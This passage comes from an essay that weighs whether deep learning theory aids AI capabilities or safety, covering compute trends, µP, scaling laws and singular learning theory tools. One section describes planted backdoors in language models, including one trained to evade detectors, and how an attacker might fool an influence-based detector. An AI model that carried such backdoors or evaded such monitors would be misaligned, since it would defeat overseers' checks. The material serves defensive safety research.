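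Compute has lately grown faster than 4.1 times a year at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This shortens both times slightly. They shorten much more if the growth rate includes progress in algorithms and data, because a developer who lacked one result would still benefit from all the others:

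| Yearly growth | What it includes | 3.7-fold gain | 1.2-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Compute, notable models | 11 months | 7 weeks |
| 5 | Compute, frontier language models | 10 months | 6 weeks |
| 8 | The same, times 1.57 (Patel and Han) | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| 14 | The same, times 2.8 (Ho and colleagues) | 6 months | 4 weeks |
| 50 | The same, times 10 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 2 weeks |

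The last three rows slightly understate the times, because the algorithmic growth rates may already include some of the gain in question. The time a result saves also depends on when it arrives, because the same gain saves less time when everything else is improving faster.

Growth in compute may slow soon. Epoch AI estimates that developers have been making training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, compute would grow only about 3.6-fold a year, and a 3.7-fold gain would again be worth a full year of progress, counting compute alone.

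### Who else would have found it

All these times are upper bounds, because a result gives developers a lead only until the time when someone else would have found it. That interval is the counterfactual delay. Suppose a result is worth a lead of t, its counterfactual delay is d, and some AI system appears a time s after the result. Without the result, the system would have appeared later by

min(t, d − s) if s is less than d, and by nothing otherwise.

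Suppose a result has a lead of 10 months and a counterfactual delay of 12 months. Without the result, a system that appeared 1 month after it would have come 10 months later, and a system that appeared 8 months after it would have come 4 months later. A system that appeared 18 months after it would have come at the same time, because its developers would by then have had the result from another source. So even the Chinchilla rule has probably had little effect on when systems built in 2026 arrive, unless the early lead had lasting side effects.

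It is hard to judge how much later another group would have found the Chinchilla rule. Kaplan's rule stood for two years while companies spent heavily on large models, so the correction might have taken another year or more. But mistakes of this kind get easier to spot as compute budgets grow. By Gundlach's formula, following Kaplan's rule wastes almost none of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but about 94% at 10²⁴. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that improvements whose advantage grows with scale generally become easier to notice. If the Transformer had never been invented, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so someone would soon notice. Forethought adds that such improvements also bring a larger gain if people find them later. A long delay is therefore less likely than for a small, constant gain, but it would set developers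 back further.

Companies may also have had the result without publishing it. Ho and colleagues thought OpenAI probably had a better understanding of scaling laws than Kaplan's when it trained GPT-4, but OpenAI could have learned it from DeepMind's paper or worked it out alone. Publishing a result doesn't help a company that already has it, but it can help competitors catch up, so it may speed up the field as a whole without speeding up the leader.

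Fitted rules are an obvious substitute for µP in hyperparameter transfer, and recent research shows how little compute they can take. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths, using 5% of the usual training data per trial, and fitted a power law to the best values. Patel and Han fitted theirs using three model sizes and two ratios of data to parameters. Both teams needed good learning rates across a range of model sizes and found them by measurement. Their models were tiny, and a fitted line is riskier to use far outside the measured range, but DeepSeek has used the same approach for full-sized models. Without the work on µP, a usable rule would therefore probably have arrived soon anyway, even if µP itself would have taken longer.

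The AI safety company Conjecture thinks researchers are too quick to assume that someone else would have made their discovery. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) replies to Paul Christiano, who had argued that someone else would have developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training a model on people's preferences. Conjecture points out that few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, so obvious ideas can go unused. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of users of the game AI Dungeon knew about this a few years before it became widely known. Conjecture also warns that if every safety researcher dismisses their own small acceleration, the total could be large. For example, twenty results that each bring a system forward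 by one week add up to almost five months. A funder with many grants in this field should therefore add up their effects, allowing for the overlaps that Gundlach's ablations revealed.

### Effects that could make the speed-up larger

Conjecture's other argument is that progress grows exponentially, so a small push early on has large effects later. This is true of capability at a given date, but not of how much sooner AI reaches a given level. If a result moves an exponential curve forward by one month, AI reaches every later level one month sooner, however steep the curve gets. For AI to reach those levels more than a month sooner, the result would have to raise the rate of progress.

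Early access to a result could also speed up other AI research. A developer can spend the compute it saves on more experiments, and a better model may bring in more revenue and investment. Developers would keep these benefits after others found the same result. If early access made all other AI research 2% faster for a year, all later systems would arrive about a week sooner. Nobody has measured this effect for the Chinchilla rule or µP, so 2% is only an illustration, but for systems far in the future, the lasting side effects may matter more than the original saving.

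Gains that grow with scale also favour the developers with the most compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold they expect from ten years of better hardware. At 2023 compute budgets, their estimate is in the thousands. An estimate made at the scale of an average model may therefore be too low for the largest developers, who matter most to people worried about dangerous systems.

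Compute-equivalent gain also misses some of the benefit. Patel and Han argue that the main value of new model designs was that they let developers use more compute, by preventing unstable training and getting around memory limits. Gundlach and colleagues say the same of several changes that saved little compute but made training more reliable. This is partly true of hyperparameter transfer too. If a developer would not have risked a very large run without µP, the compute saved on tuning understates µP's value.

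Theory also trains people whom frontier labs want to hire. Yang worked on µP and then co-founded xAI, and Barkeshli works at Meta's superintelligence lab. Such moves can also help safety. Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, joined OpenAI to research alignment and later ran its language model alignment team (Filan 2021). These cases show that some theorists move to frontier labs, but not that safety grants caused the moves, and nobody seems to have counted how many grant recipients join these labs.

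The average effect of one more researcher is small. If a grant programme added five people to a workforce of 5,000 and output rose in proportion, research would go 0.1% faster, which is about nine hours a year. But the average is misleading when a few people have much more influence than the rest. A theorist who co-founds a lab may affect AI progress more through the lab than through any of their theorems.

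### When AI systems do the research

The past is a less reliable guide now that AI systems do much of the labs' work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much this was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

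METR based the comparison on a combined score from many tests, most of which have checkable answers. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year and has risen by about 29 a year since October 2025, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. The 80% figure is METR's guess. The doubling of the growth rate is better supported, although under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the new rate was anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one.

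When AI progresses faster, any one efficiency gain saves less time. If the test score rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data), doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly growth factor of effective compute, so a factor of 14 becomes about 200. A 3.7-fold gain then saves 3 months instead of 6, and a 1.2-fold gain saves less than two weeks.

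Automation should also shorten counterfactual delays. AI agents can run the kind of sweep that exposed Kaplan's error or fit a rule for the learning rate, because each trial has a clear score. Patel and Han report a similar point from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could find by testing. A lab whose agents can rediscover a result in a few weeks gains little when an outside theorist publishes it, though smaller developers with fewer agents and less compute would gain more.

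Theory could instead become more valuable if ideas are plentiful and compute for testing them is scarce. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that labs may also make the opposite mistake and drop a method that would do very well at large scale because it looks unimpressive in a small test. A theory that predicted from small experiments which methods would scale could prevent both mistakes. Suppose a lab's agents propose 100 changes, 5 of which work at full size, and the lab has enough compute for 10 large tests. If it chose which changes to test at random, it would find 0.5 good ones on average. If theory could first rule out 80 of the bad changes without losing any good ones, the same 10 tests would find 2.5 on average, five times as many.

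The field can currently do only part of this. µP makes it less likely that a badly scaled learning rate will hide a good idea in a small test. If a theory could also predict scaling exponents reliably, automated researchers could immediately use it to decide which designs to test at full size. A lab might gain far more from such a theory than the compute saved in any single training run.

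## What safety research has gained from the theory so far

Companies demonstrably use µP and scaling laws, whatever the exact speed-up. We should judge the safety benefits by the same test, asking what researchers computed, on which model, with what result, and whether anyone uses it on a deployed system. Singular learning theory is the fairest test case, because Timaeus and its collaborators have spent several years turning it into measuring tools for safety research. They and others have tried these tools on language models with billions of parameters. The best results are a method for detecting hidden backdoors and a method for reducing a bias by re-weighting the training data. Both worked in experiments, but neither paper reports a developer using its method on a deployed system.

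### Complexity as a volume

Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, or very nearly. Singular learning theory measures how much room there is for such variation. Take a trained network and gather all the nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. They fill a region of some volume V. As ε gets smaller the region shrinks, roughly as

V ∝ ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full law has another factor, a power of log(1/ε), which changes much more slowly.)

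A network with a single weight w shows how λ depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose training ends at w = 0 and the loss nearby is w². The loss stays below ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε. This range has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The w⁴ curve has a smaller λ because it is flatter at the bottom. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the range tenfold for w² but only about threefold for w⁴.

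If the data constrain all d weights of a network, λ = d/2, and every direction that the data leave free lowers it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights, where the loss is (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the data constrain only one direction and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Because λ is roughly half the number of constrained directions, researchers use it to measure the complexity of what a network has learned.

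Watanabe showed that if two solutions fit n training examples equally well, an ideal Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower λ, by odds of about n to the power of the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds are about a million to one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this result to safety, arguing that training may favour a simple shortcut over the intended solution.

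### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ directly for a large transformer. Edmund Lau and colleagues devised an estimate that uses random samples of weight settings near the trained ones. The probability of drawing a setting is proportional to exp(−τ × rise in loss), so settings with a much higher loss seldom come up, and a larger τ makes them rarer still. For the one-weight loss w², the average rise across the samples works out at 1/(2τ). For w⁴ it is 1/(4τ). In general it is close to λ/τ, which gives

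λ ≈ τ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network).

To draw the samples, researchers usually start from the trained weights and keep taking small training steps, adding random noise and a pull back towards the starting point to each step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that Lau and colleagues detected differences in complexity between models trained under different settings even when their training losses were similar. The estimate can therefore provide information that the loss does not.

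It also depends on how the researcher sets up the sampler. Ji and colleagues work out what happens when the loss is an exact bowl. A direction with curvature μ then adds

½ × s/(1 + s), with s = τr²μ,

to the estimate, where r is the distance that the pull lets the samples wander. A direction with s = 1 adds 0.25. If τ is ten times larger, the same direction adds 0.45. Two groups with different settings can therefore report quite different numbers for the same network.

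Ji and colleagues found a worse problem in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. Under the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. A pull strong enough to prevent this far outweighed the effect of the loss, so the samples reflected little except the pull.

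### What the estimates track

Nobody knows the true λ of a large model, but estimates of it can be checked indirectly by compressing the model. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that a message of length about λ log n can describe a solution precisely enough for n examples, so a network with a higher λ should be harder to compress. They then compressed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits, and measured how much compression each model could take before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated λ tended to be less compressible. When the researchers reduced the number of bits per weight, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

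This suggests the estimates put models in a sensible order even if the individual values are wrong. Companies have reason to compress models. For safety, Urdshals and colleagues hope a measure of complexity could distinguish a network that memorised its training data from one that found a general rule, which would help predict its behaviour in new situations.

Other researchers have measured how λ changes during training. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a grant proposal from 2024, summarises several of these experiments. In small transformers, researchers used λ to identify stages of development, including some in which λ fell a lot while the loss changed only slightly. In a language model with three million parameters, they estimated λ separately for each attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The estimates changed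 as the heads took on different roles, and showed that some heads had partly specialised in computer code.

These experiments support one step in the argument for warnings during training, since they show that a measurable quantity can reveal a change in a model that hardly affects the loss. But the changes were in ordinary language skills, and none of the experiments tested whether λ moves before a model becomes deceptive or otherwise dangerous.

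In November 2026, the UCLA team of Ji, Wang and Sun ran a more demanding test, asking whether λ could show when and where a mechanism forms inside a pretrained language model. They needed a mechanism identified by other means, so they chose the matching of nested brackets and located a five-stage circuit for it in Pythia-1B by interfering with parts of the model and recording how its predictions changed. They then measured the shape of the loss around each of the model's 144 components at all 154 saved points in training, using a sampler that stayed where the model's predictions were preserved.

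When a component's total curvature changed, its effect on the predictions tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But much of this was a trend shared by the whole model, so total curvature is better evidence that something is changing than of where. Researchers could also measure total curvature without singular learning theory. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, distinguished individual components but did not track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. Pythia-1B is also not very good at the task, choosing the right closing bracket about 60% of the time.

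### From reading structure to writing it

A measure of complexity gives no indication of which training data produced a structure. For this, researchers borrowed the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it means how strongly a material responds to an outside influence, such as a magnet to a magnetic field. In a neural network, the outside influence is a small change in the training data. The susceptibility of some measured property φ to a training example x is

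χ = −Cov(φ, loss on x − average loss),

where Cov is the covariance across the same kind of samples used to estimate λ. Suppose φ tends to be high in the samples that do badly on x. Giving x more weight in training makes those samples less likely, so φ should fall. The formula predicts this response without any retraining.

A researcher can calculate the susceptibility χ for many properties and examples and put the results in a table. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet use such a table in reverse, choosing how the properties should change and solving for the smallest re-weighting of the data that would produce that change. For example, a researcher might want a property to rise by 10 when its susceptibilities to two examples are 3 and 1. The smallest re-weighting raises the first example's weight by 3 and the second's by 1, since 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10.

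Wang and Murfet first tried this on the three-million-parameter model. Language models usually develop an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. After "the cat … the", it predicts "cat". They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to this circuit, and trained 16 new models, four for each weight they gave those tokens:

| Weight on the chosen tokens | Effect on the induction circuit |
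|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never formed |
| 1 (normal training) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier |
| 4 | Formed earlier still, often with three induction heads |

Removing the tokens also raised the model's loss on normal text and disrupted its responses to numbers and parts of words. Moreover, the induction circuit is useful, so the experiment shows that re-weighting can control a structure, but not that it can selectively remove a harmful one.

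The second experiment is closer to the safety problem, because two different rules fitted the training data perfectly. Transformers had to judge whether a string of up to 40 brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could therefore succeed either by checking the nesting, as intended, or just by counting brackets. Its accuracy on the omitted strings showed which rule it had learned, since checking the nesting would give accuracy near 1 and counting would give accuracy near 0.

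Wang and Murfet used the susceptibilities of 30 existing models to pick out two kinds of string, each of which should favour one rule over the other. For each kind, they replaced some ordinary strings in a copy of the data with more strings of that kind. They trained 100 models on each version. Both rules still gave the right answer on every training string. Models trained on the original data had an average accuracy of 0.310 on the omitted strings. Adding strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end lowered the average to 0.004, and all 100 models learned to count. Adding the other kind raised it only to 0.497.

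The method worked almost perfectly in the unwanted direction but only partly in the wanted one. The theory's explanation for the improvement was also wrong. Wang and Murfet had chosen the second set of strings to raise λ for counting, but λ fell, most of all for models that checked the nesting. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a theory of small changes.

### Re-weighting a real preference dataset

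*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a much larger model and a practical problem. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long answers with elaborate formatting, even wrong ones. Wang and colleagues turned Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, into a reward model by training it on about 75,000 pairs of answers, each labeled with the one chosen by people or other models.

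They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test in which the reward model has to choose the better of two answers. In its Easy pairs, the better answer also has the fancier style. In its Hard pairs, the worse answer does. They calculated the susceptibility of the losses on these groups to every training pair, asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard, and retrained with the resulting weights. They also tried a finer target that treated chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question separately. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over five runs:

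| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2, a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

Guessing would score 50%, so style had misled the original model on most of the Hard pairs. The three-part target cut the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. It did not make the model more accurate overall, and accuracy on Hard questions about code stayed at 29%. The finer target improved the overall RM-Bench score, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score more than the three-part target did.

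Researchers can also use the weights to explain a failure. Under the three-part target, the model's accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal fell from 96% to 52% on Easy pairs. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method had lowered the weights of these pairs, partly because of their length. When they restored the pairs' normal weight and retrained the model, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, with no loss of accuracy on Hard. A developer could use this kind of diagnosis because it identifies specific data to repair.

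The main result warrants caution because the team used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. The re-weighting was also far larger than the theory allows for. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and for these the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues say that the theory supplies only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. Still, the susceptibilities did more than penalise long answers, since a re-weighting based on length alone, with weights on a similar scale, did far worse.

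A competing method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting signals inside a trained reward model. Its best gain on Hard pairs was 13.2 points, compared with patterning's 14.2 on a different model. SteerRM needs no retraining, while patterning took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips just for the susceptibilities. So patterning has little practical advantage for this bias so far. It may be more general, though, because researchers can aim it at any fault that a test can measure.

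### Tracing behaviour to data and catching backdoors

Influence functions answer a related question: how much would a model's loss on one example change if another example had more weight in training? Simon and colleagues count data attribution, the wider field to which they belong, among theory's few practical successes. The classical formula divides by the curvature of the loss. It therefore breaks down in flat directions, such as the bottom of w⁴, where the curvature is zero. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the division by using a covariance across sampled weights, as with susceptibilities:

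influence of example i on example j = −Cov(loss on i, loss on j).

Researchers test such a formula by retraining a model on many random subsets of the data and checking whether the predicted changes in loss match the real ones. The Bayesian version matched EK-FAC, the leading approximation to the classical formula, within the margin of error on small photographs with a network of about two million parameters, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. The Bayesian version did worse than EK-FAC on a language model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling.

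On the largest Pythia models tested, the Bayesian version was about a hundred times faster. Retraining models of that size many times would have taken too much computation, so the researchers compared only speed and gave examples of what the Bayesian version found. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". The evidence for its accuracy therefore comes from small models.

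The strongest safety result comes from a University of Melbourne team outside Timaeus. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model, which behaves normally until some trigger appears in the input. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use Bayesian influence to detect when a backdoor has produced the model's output. They start with a small set of trusted examples that the model handles normally. They then disturb the weights slightly, many times, and record how the losses change on these examples and on a new input. The new input's loss should rise and fall with the losses on some of the trusted examples if the model handles it normally, and move more independently if a backdoor produced the output.

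Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work. A backdoor that interfered with normal behaviour would soon be noticed, so a well-hidden one should depend mostly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting the normal loss.

On a standard collection of backdoored image classifiers, they used a score that combines the fall in the attack's success with any loss of normal accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best competitor. At 0.1%, their method averaged 0.63, not far above doing nothing, and the best competitor averaged 0.59.

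The results for language models look better. The table gives the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Backdoor | Model | Best detector based on internal signals | Bayesian influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase, after full training | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| The same | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
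| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| One trained to hide from detectors of internal signals | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

For the fixed phrase, detectors that needed less compute did nearly as well as the influence-based one. The influence-based detector had a large advantage when the model had to infer something about the user. It also did well on the hidden backdoor, but the team had trained that backdoor to fool detectors based on internal signals. An attacker who expected an influence-based detector might train the backdoor to fool that instead.

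Applying the method to a deployed system would be difficult. It needs many more passes through the model than a detector that reads internal signals once, so Keenan and colleagues propose using it as a second check on inputs that a less compute-intensive monitor has already flagged. False alarms are another reason to use it this way. If the method wrongly flagged 1% of normal inputs, a service with 100 million requests a day would have a million false alarms daily. The model must also answer the trusted examples correctly for the right reasons, which is harder to verify than whether its answers are correct. Finally, researchers planted all of these backdoors, and it is unknown whether a model that became deceptive by itself would leave the same trace.

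Singular learning theory deserves only part of the credit for this result. It supplied the practice of sampling around a single trained network, but statisticians had already used the covariance formula under another name, and Keenan and colleagues explain their detector with ordinary curvature rather than λ. As with Muon, a theory suggested a useful tool that people can also justify without it.

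### Cost, size and the Bayesian assumption

Measuring the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. Wang and Murfet argue that this ratio should fall as models get larger. If model and data are scaled up together, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed set of examples grows only in proportion to it. For a model 100 times larger, the ratio would fall from 500 to 5.

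The reply works for measuring a sample of the data, but patterning needs a weight for every training example. If the number of examples also grows 100-fold, the ratio stays at 500. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities, or re-weighting the data only at critical moments in training, but they haven't demonstrated either yet.

Wang and colleagues found another way to save compute, similar to hyperparameter transfer. They reused the weights from the 9-billion-parameter reward model to train others. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, more than in the original, and by 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version, nearly as much as in the original. It rose by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. A developer might therefore measure susceptibilities on a small model and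 apply the weights to a larger model in the same family, though 27 billion parameters is a small fraction of the trillion in a model like Kimi K2.

The sampler is a weak point in all of these methods. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to choose its settings, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its samples may not follow the distribution the theory assumes. However, Keenan and colleagues found that detection worked about equally well over a wide range of settings, and Kreer and colleagues found the same for images. That is reassuring when a researcher can check the output against a known answer, such as a planted backdoor, but it would be much less reassuring when there is no known answer, such as when testing whether a model is hiding a goal.

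The objection that training is not Bayesian affects predictions about which solution training will reach, because those predictions assume that it is. It does not affect the backdoor detector, which relies on the shape of the loss around a trained network, and that shape can be measured however the network was trained. Wang and Murfet call the assumption a hypothesis with some support. They count their own experiments as further evidence for it, because interventions derived from Bayesian theory changed the results of ordinary training.

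The bracket task is also evidence against a strict version. The original training set had 200,000 strings, so if the two rules differed in λ by just 1, an ideal Bayesian learner would favour the simpler one by about 200,000 to one. But some models learned to count and others to check the nesting, depending on their random starting weights and the order of the data. Unless the two rules have almost the same λ, ordinary training's preference for simplicity is real but much weaker than the theory predicts.

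This matters for the most ambitious safety use of the theory. Wang and Murfet give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching cheese that is usually in a corner. The agent may learn to go to the corner instead, because that is simpler. They hope to choose data that make such unwanted solutions more complex and therefore less likely. To do this, a developer would have to know which unwanted solution to target and how strongly training responds to complexity. Wang and Murfet concede that the connection between the quantities they control and safety in practice needs further study.

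### What Timaeus promised and delivered

Timaeus's 2024 proposal listed four projects that would apply the theory to immediate safety problems. In August 2026, Hoogland posted a final account of what had happened to them:

| Proposed project | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A test that looks at how a model works inside, tried on planted deception and backdoors | Unpublished. Other researchers developed some of its main ideas first, and some of the rest went into the compression paper. |
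| A backdoor detector based on λ | Not built. Other researchers succeeded with Bayesian influence functions. |
| A study of whether a preference for simplicity makes deception harder to train away | Became the position paper *You Are What You Eat*, with applied work continuing in patterning |
| A study of jailbreaks that put many examples in the prompt | Not done. Timaeus studied related questions in another project. |

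Timaeus delivered none of the four projects as proposed. Donors gave it only about an eighth of the money it asked for, which is a good reason to drop some of them. But other funders kept the organisation going, and Hoogland also cites changes in priorities. The account omits a fifth proposed project, already under way in 2024, to measure how easily further training can undo a model's safety training.

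The record on tools is better. In 2024, Timaeus had limited experience estimating λ for models with hundreds of millions of parameters, but believed it could reach billions. It did, and researchers elsewhere, including the Melbourne team that built the backdoor detector, then adopted its methods. Timaeus has roughly delivered methods that others can use, but not the specific safety results a funder might have expected.

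Adam Gleave of the research group FAR AI, an informal adviser to Timaeus, supported the grant in 2024 with a reservation. Gleave had seen other elegant theories explain little about real networks, and gave the neural tangent kernel, the mathematical description of the "lazy" regime, as an example. Two years later, the tools have done more than one might have expected from that comparison. The bracket and reward-model experiments show that susceptibilities can identify data that change a model's behaviour, though in both cases the theory predicted the direction of the main effect better than its size or cause.

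## Sorting theory results by who can use them

Funders shouldn't treat all theory results alike, because theory's uses in training and in safety are so uneven. Five questions help them judge a new result before anyone has used it.

### Five questions

1. Does the result predict average loss, or does it predict internal structure and behaviour in new situations? Developers can apply a formula for loss at once, but safety depends more on how two models with the same loss differ.
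2. Does it name a setting that a training team can change? A team can try a new learning rate the same afternoon. A theorem about the shape of the loss needs more research before anyone can act on it, which delays both the benefit and the harm.
3. Could that team get the same answer cheaply by trial? If so, the theory makes little difference either way. Trial works well for settings that lower the loss, because every run gives a clear score, and badly for behaviour that is rare or concealed.
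4. Does a safety team need the result for a decision it now makes badly? Such decisions include when to stop a run, which data to remove and whether to release a model. If no decision depends on a result, it may improve understanding without making any system safer.
5. Would the safety value survive if only the largest developers used it? They have the weights, data and compute that many of these tools need, and they will probably build the most dangerous systems. A method for catching faults before release would still be useful in their hands alone. A method that lets outsiders check a developer's claims would not.

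The answers affect the earlier formula for a theory's expected effect, pS − qC, in different ways, so they shouldn't be added up like points. A prediction about loss and a named setting both raise q, the chance that people use the theory to speed up AI. A pressing safety decision raises p, the chance that they use it for safety. If trial and error can easily replace the theory, both terms shrink.

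The placements in this table are editorial judgements about each result as it stood in late 2026, not findings from the literature.

| Result | Predicts | Names a training setting? | Cheap to find by trial? | Improves a poor safety decision? | Safety value if only the largest developers use it? | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| µP | Loss, stable training | Yes | Mostly | No | Little | Capability |
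| Compute-optimal allocation | Loss | Yes | Yes, on small models | Slightly, through forecasts | Some | Capability |
| Critical batch size | Loss, training time | Yes | Yes | No | Little | Capability, small effect |
| Edge-of-stability theory | Path of training | Yes | Mostly | Not yet | Unknown | Capability, weakly |
| Order of concept learning | Internal structure | Partly | Only for skills with tests | Possibly | Yes | Neither |
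| Feature geometry | Internal structure | No | No | Yes, indirectly | Yes | Safety |
| Local learning coefficient | Internal structure | No | No | Possibly | Yes | Safety, weakly |
| Data attribution | Behaviour | Yes, the data | Partly | Yes | Yes | Safety while costly, both once cheap |
| Estimates of rare outputs | Behaviour | No | No | Yes | Yes | Safety |

The placements of edge-of-stability theory and the order of concept learning are the least certain, because each depends on a link to behaviour that nobody has established. The placement of the local learning coefficient is the next least certain. The placements of µP and critical batch size are the most certain.

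### Results about training settings

µP is an easy case. It gives a training team numbers to use, and no safety decision waits on them. Compute-optimal allocation is slightly harder to place, because the same formula also lets a developer forecast a model's loss before training it. But loss is a poor guide to dangerous abilities, so the main users are still people who want a better model for the same money.

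Critical batch size concerns how far a team can shorten a run by using more chips at once. Each training step uses a gradient estimated from a batch of B examples. If G is the true gradient and Σ describes how much the gradients of single examples vary, the squared noise in the estimate is tr(Σ)/B, where tr(Σ) adds up the variances over all the weights. The noise is as large as the gradient itself when

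B = tr(Σ)/|G|².

Well below this size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps. Well above it, the estimate is already good and extra examples are mostly wasted. Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed this noise scale in 2018 as an estimate of the critical batch size B_c. In their model,

steps = S_min(1 + B_c/B) and examples = D_min(1 + B/B_c),

where S_min and D_min are the fewest steps and examples that could reach the target loss. A batch of exactly B_c therefore takes twice the minimum of each.

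OpenAI mentioned the noise scale in its GPT-3 report, but the measure turned out to be unreliable. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction, and language models satisfy neither condition. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the noise scale with direct measurements on two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude.

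To measure the critical batch size directly, Merrill and colleagues continued training from a saved point with several batch sizes, for 2 billion tokens each, and chose the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. Each trial used about a third of one per cent of the 600-billion-token training budget. The critical size began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch size that grew during the run. It reached a slightly lower loss than the original model in 43% fewer steps. This saves time more than compute, since the model still has to process the data.

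Measurements are also enough for other teams. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens, so a few small runs are enough to estimate it for a large one. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law of this kind, B_c = 22.91 × D^0.47, which gives about 4.1 million tokens for a run of 152 billion. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tried four batch sizes and found that the best loss hardly changed. The best learning rate grew as B^0.56, close to the square-root rule that theorists had derived for adaptive optimizers. Theory supplied the idea of a threshold and a good guess at the learning rate, but a team without either could have found usable settings in a short sweep. So this work clearly helps capability more than safety, though it has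 probably sped up AI very little.

Edge-of-stability theory explains why the steepest curvature of the loss hovers near 2/η during training. A loss with two weights shows the mechanism:

L = ½ c(y) x²

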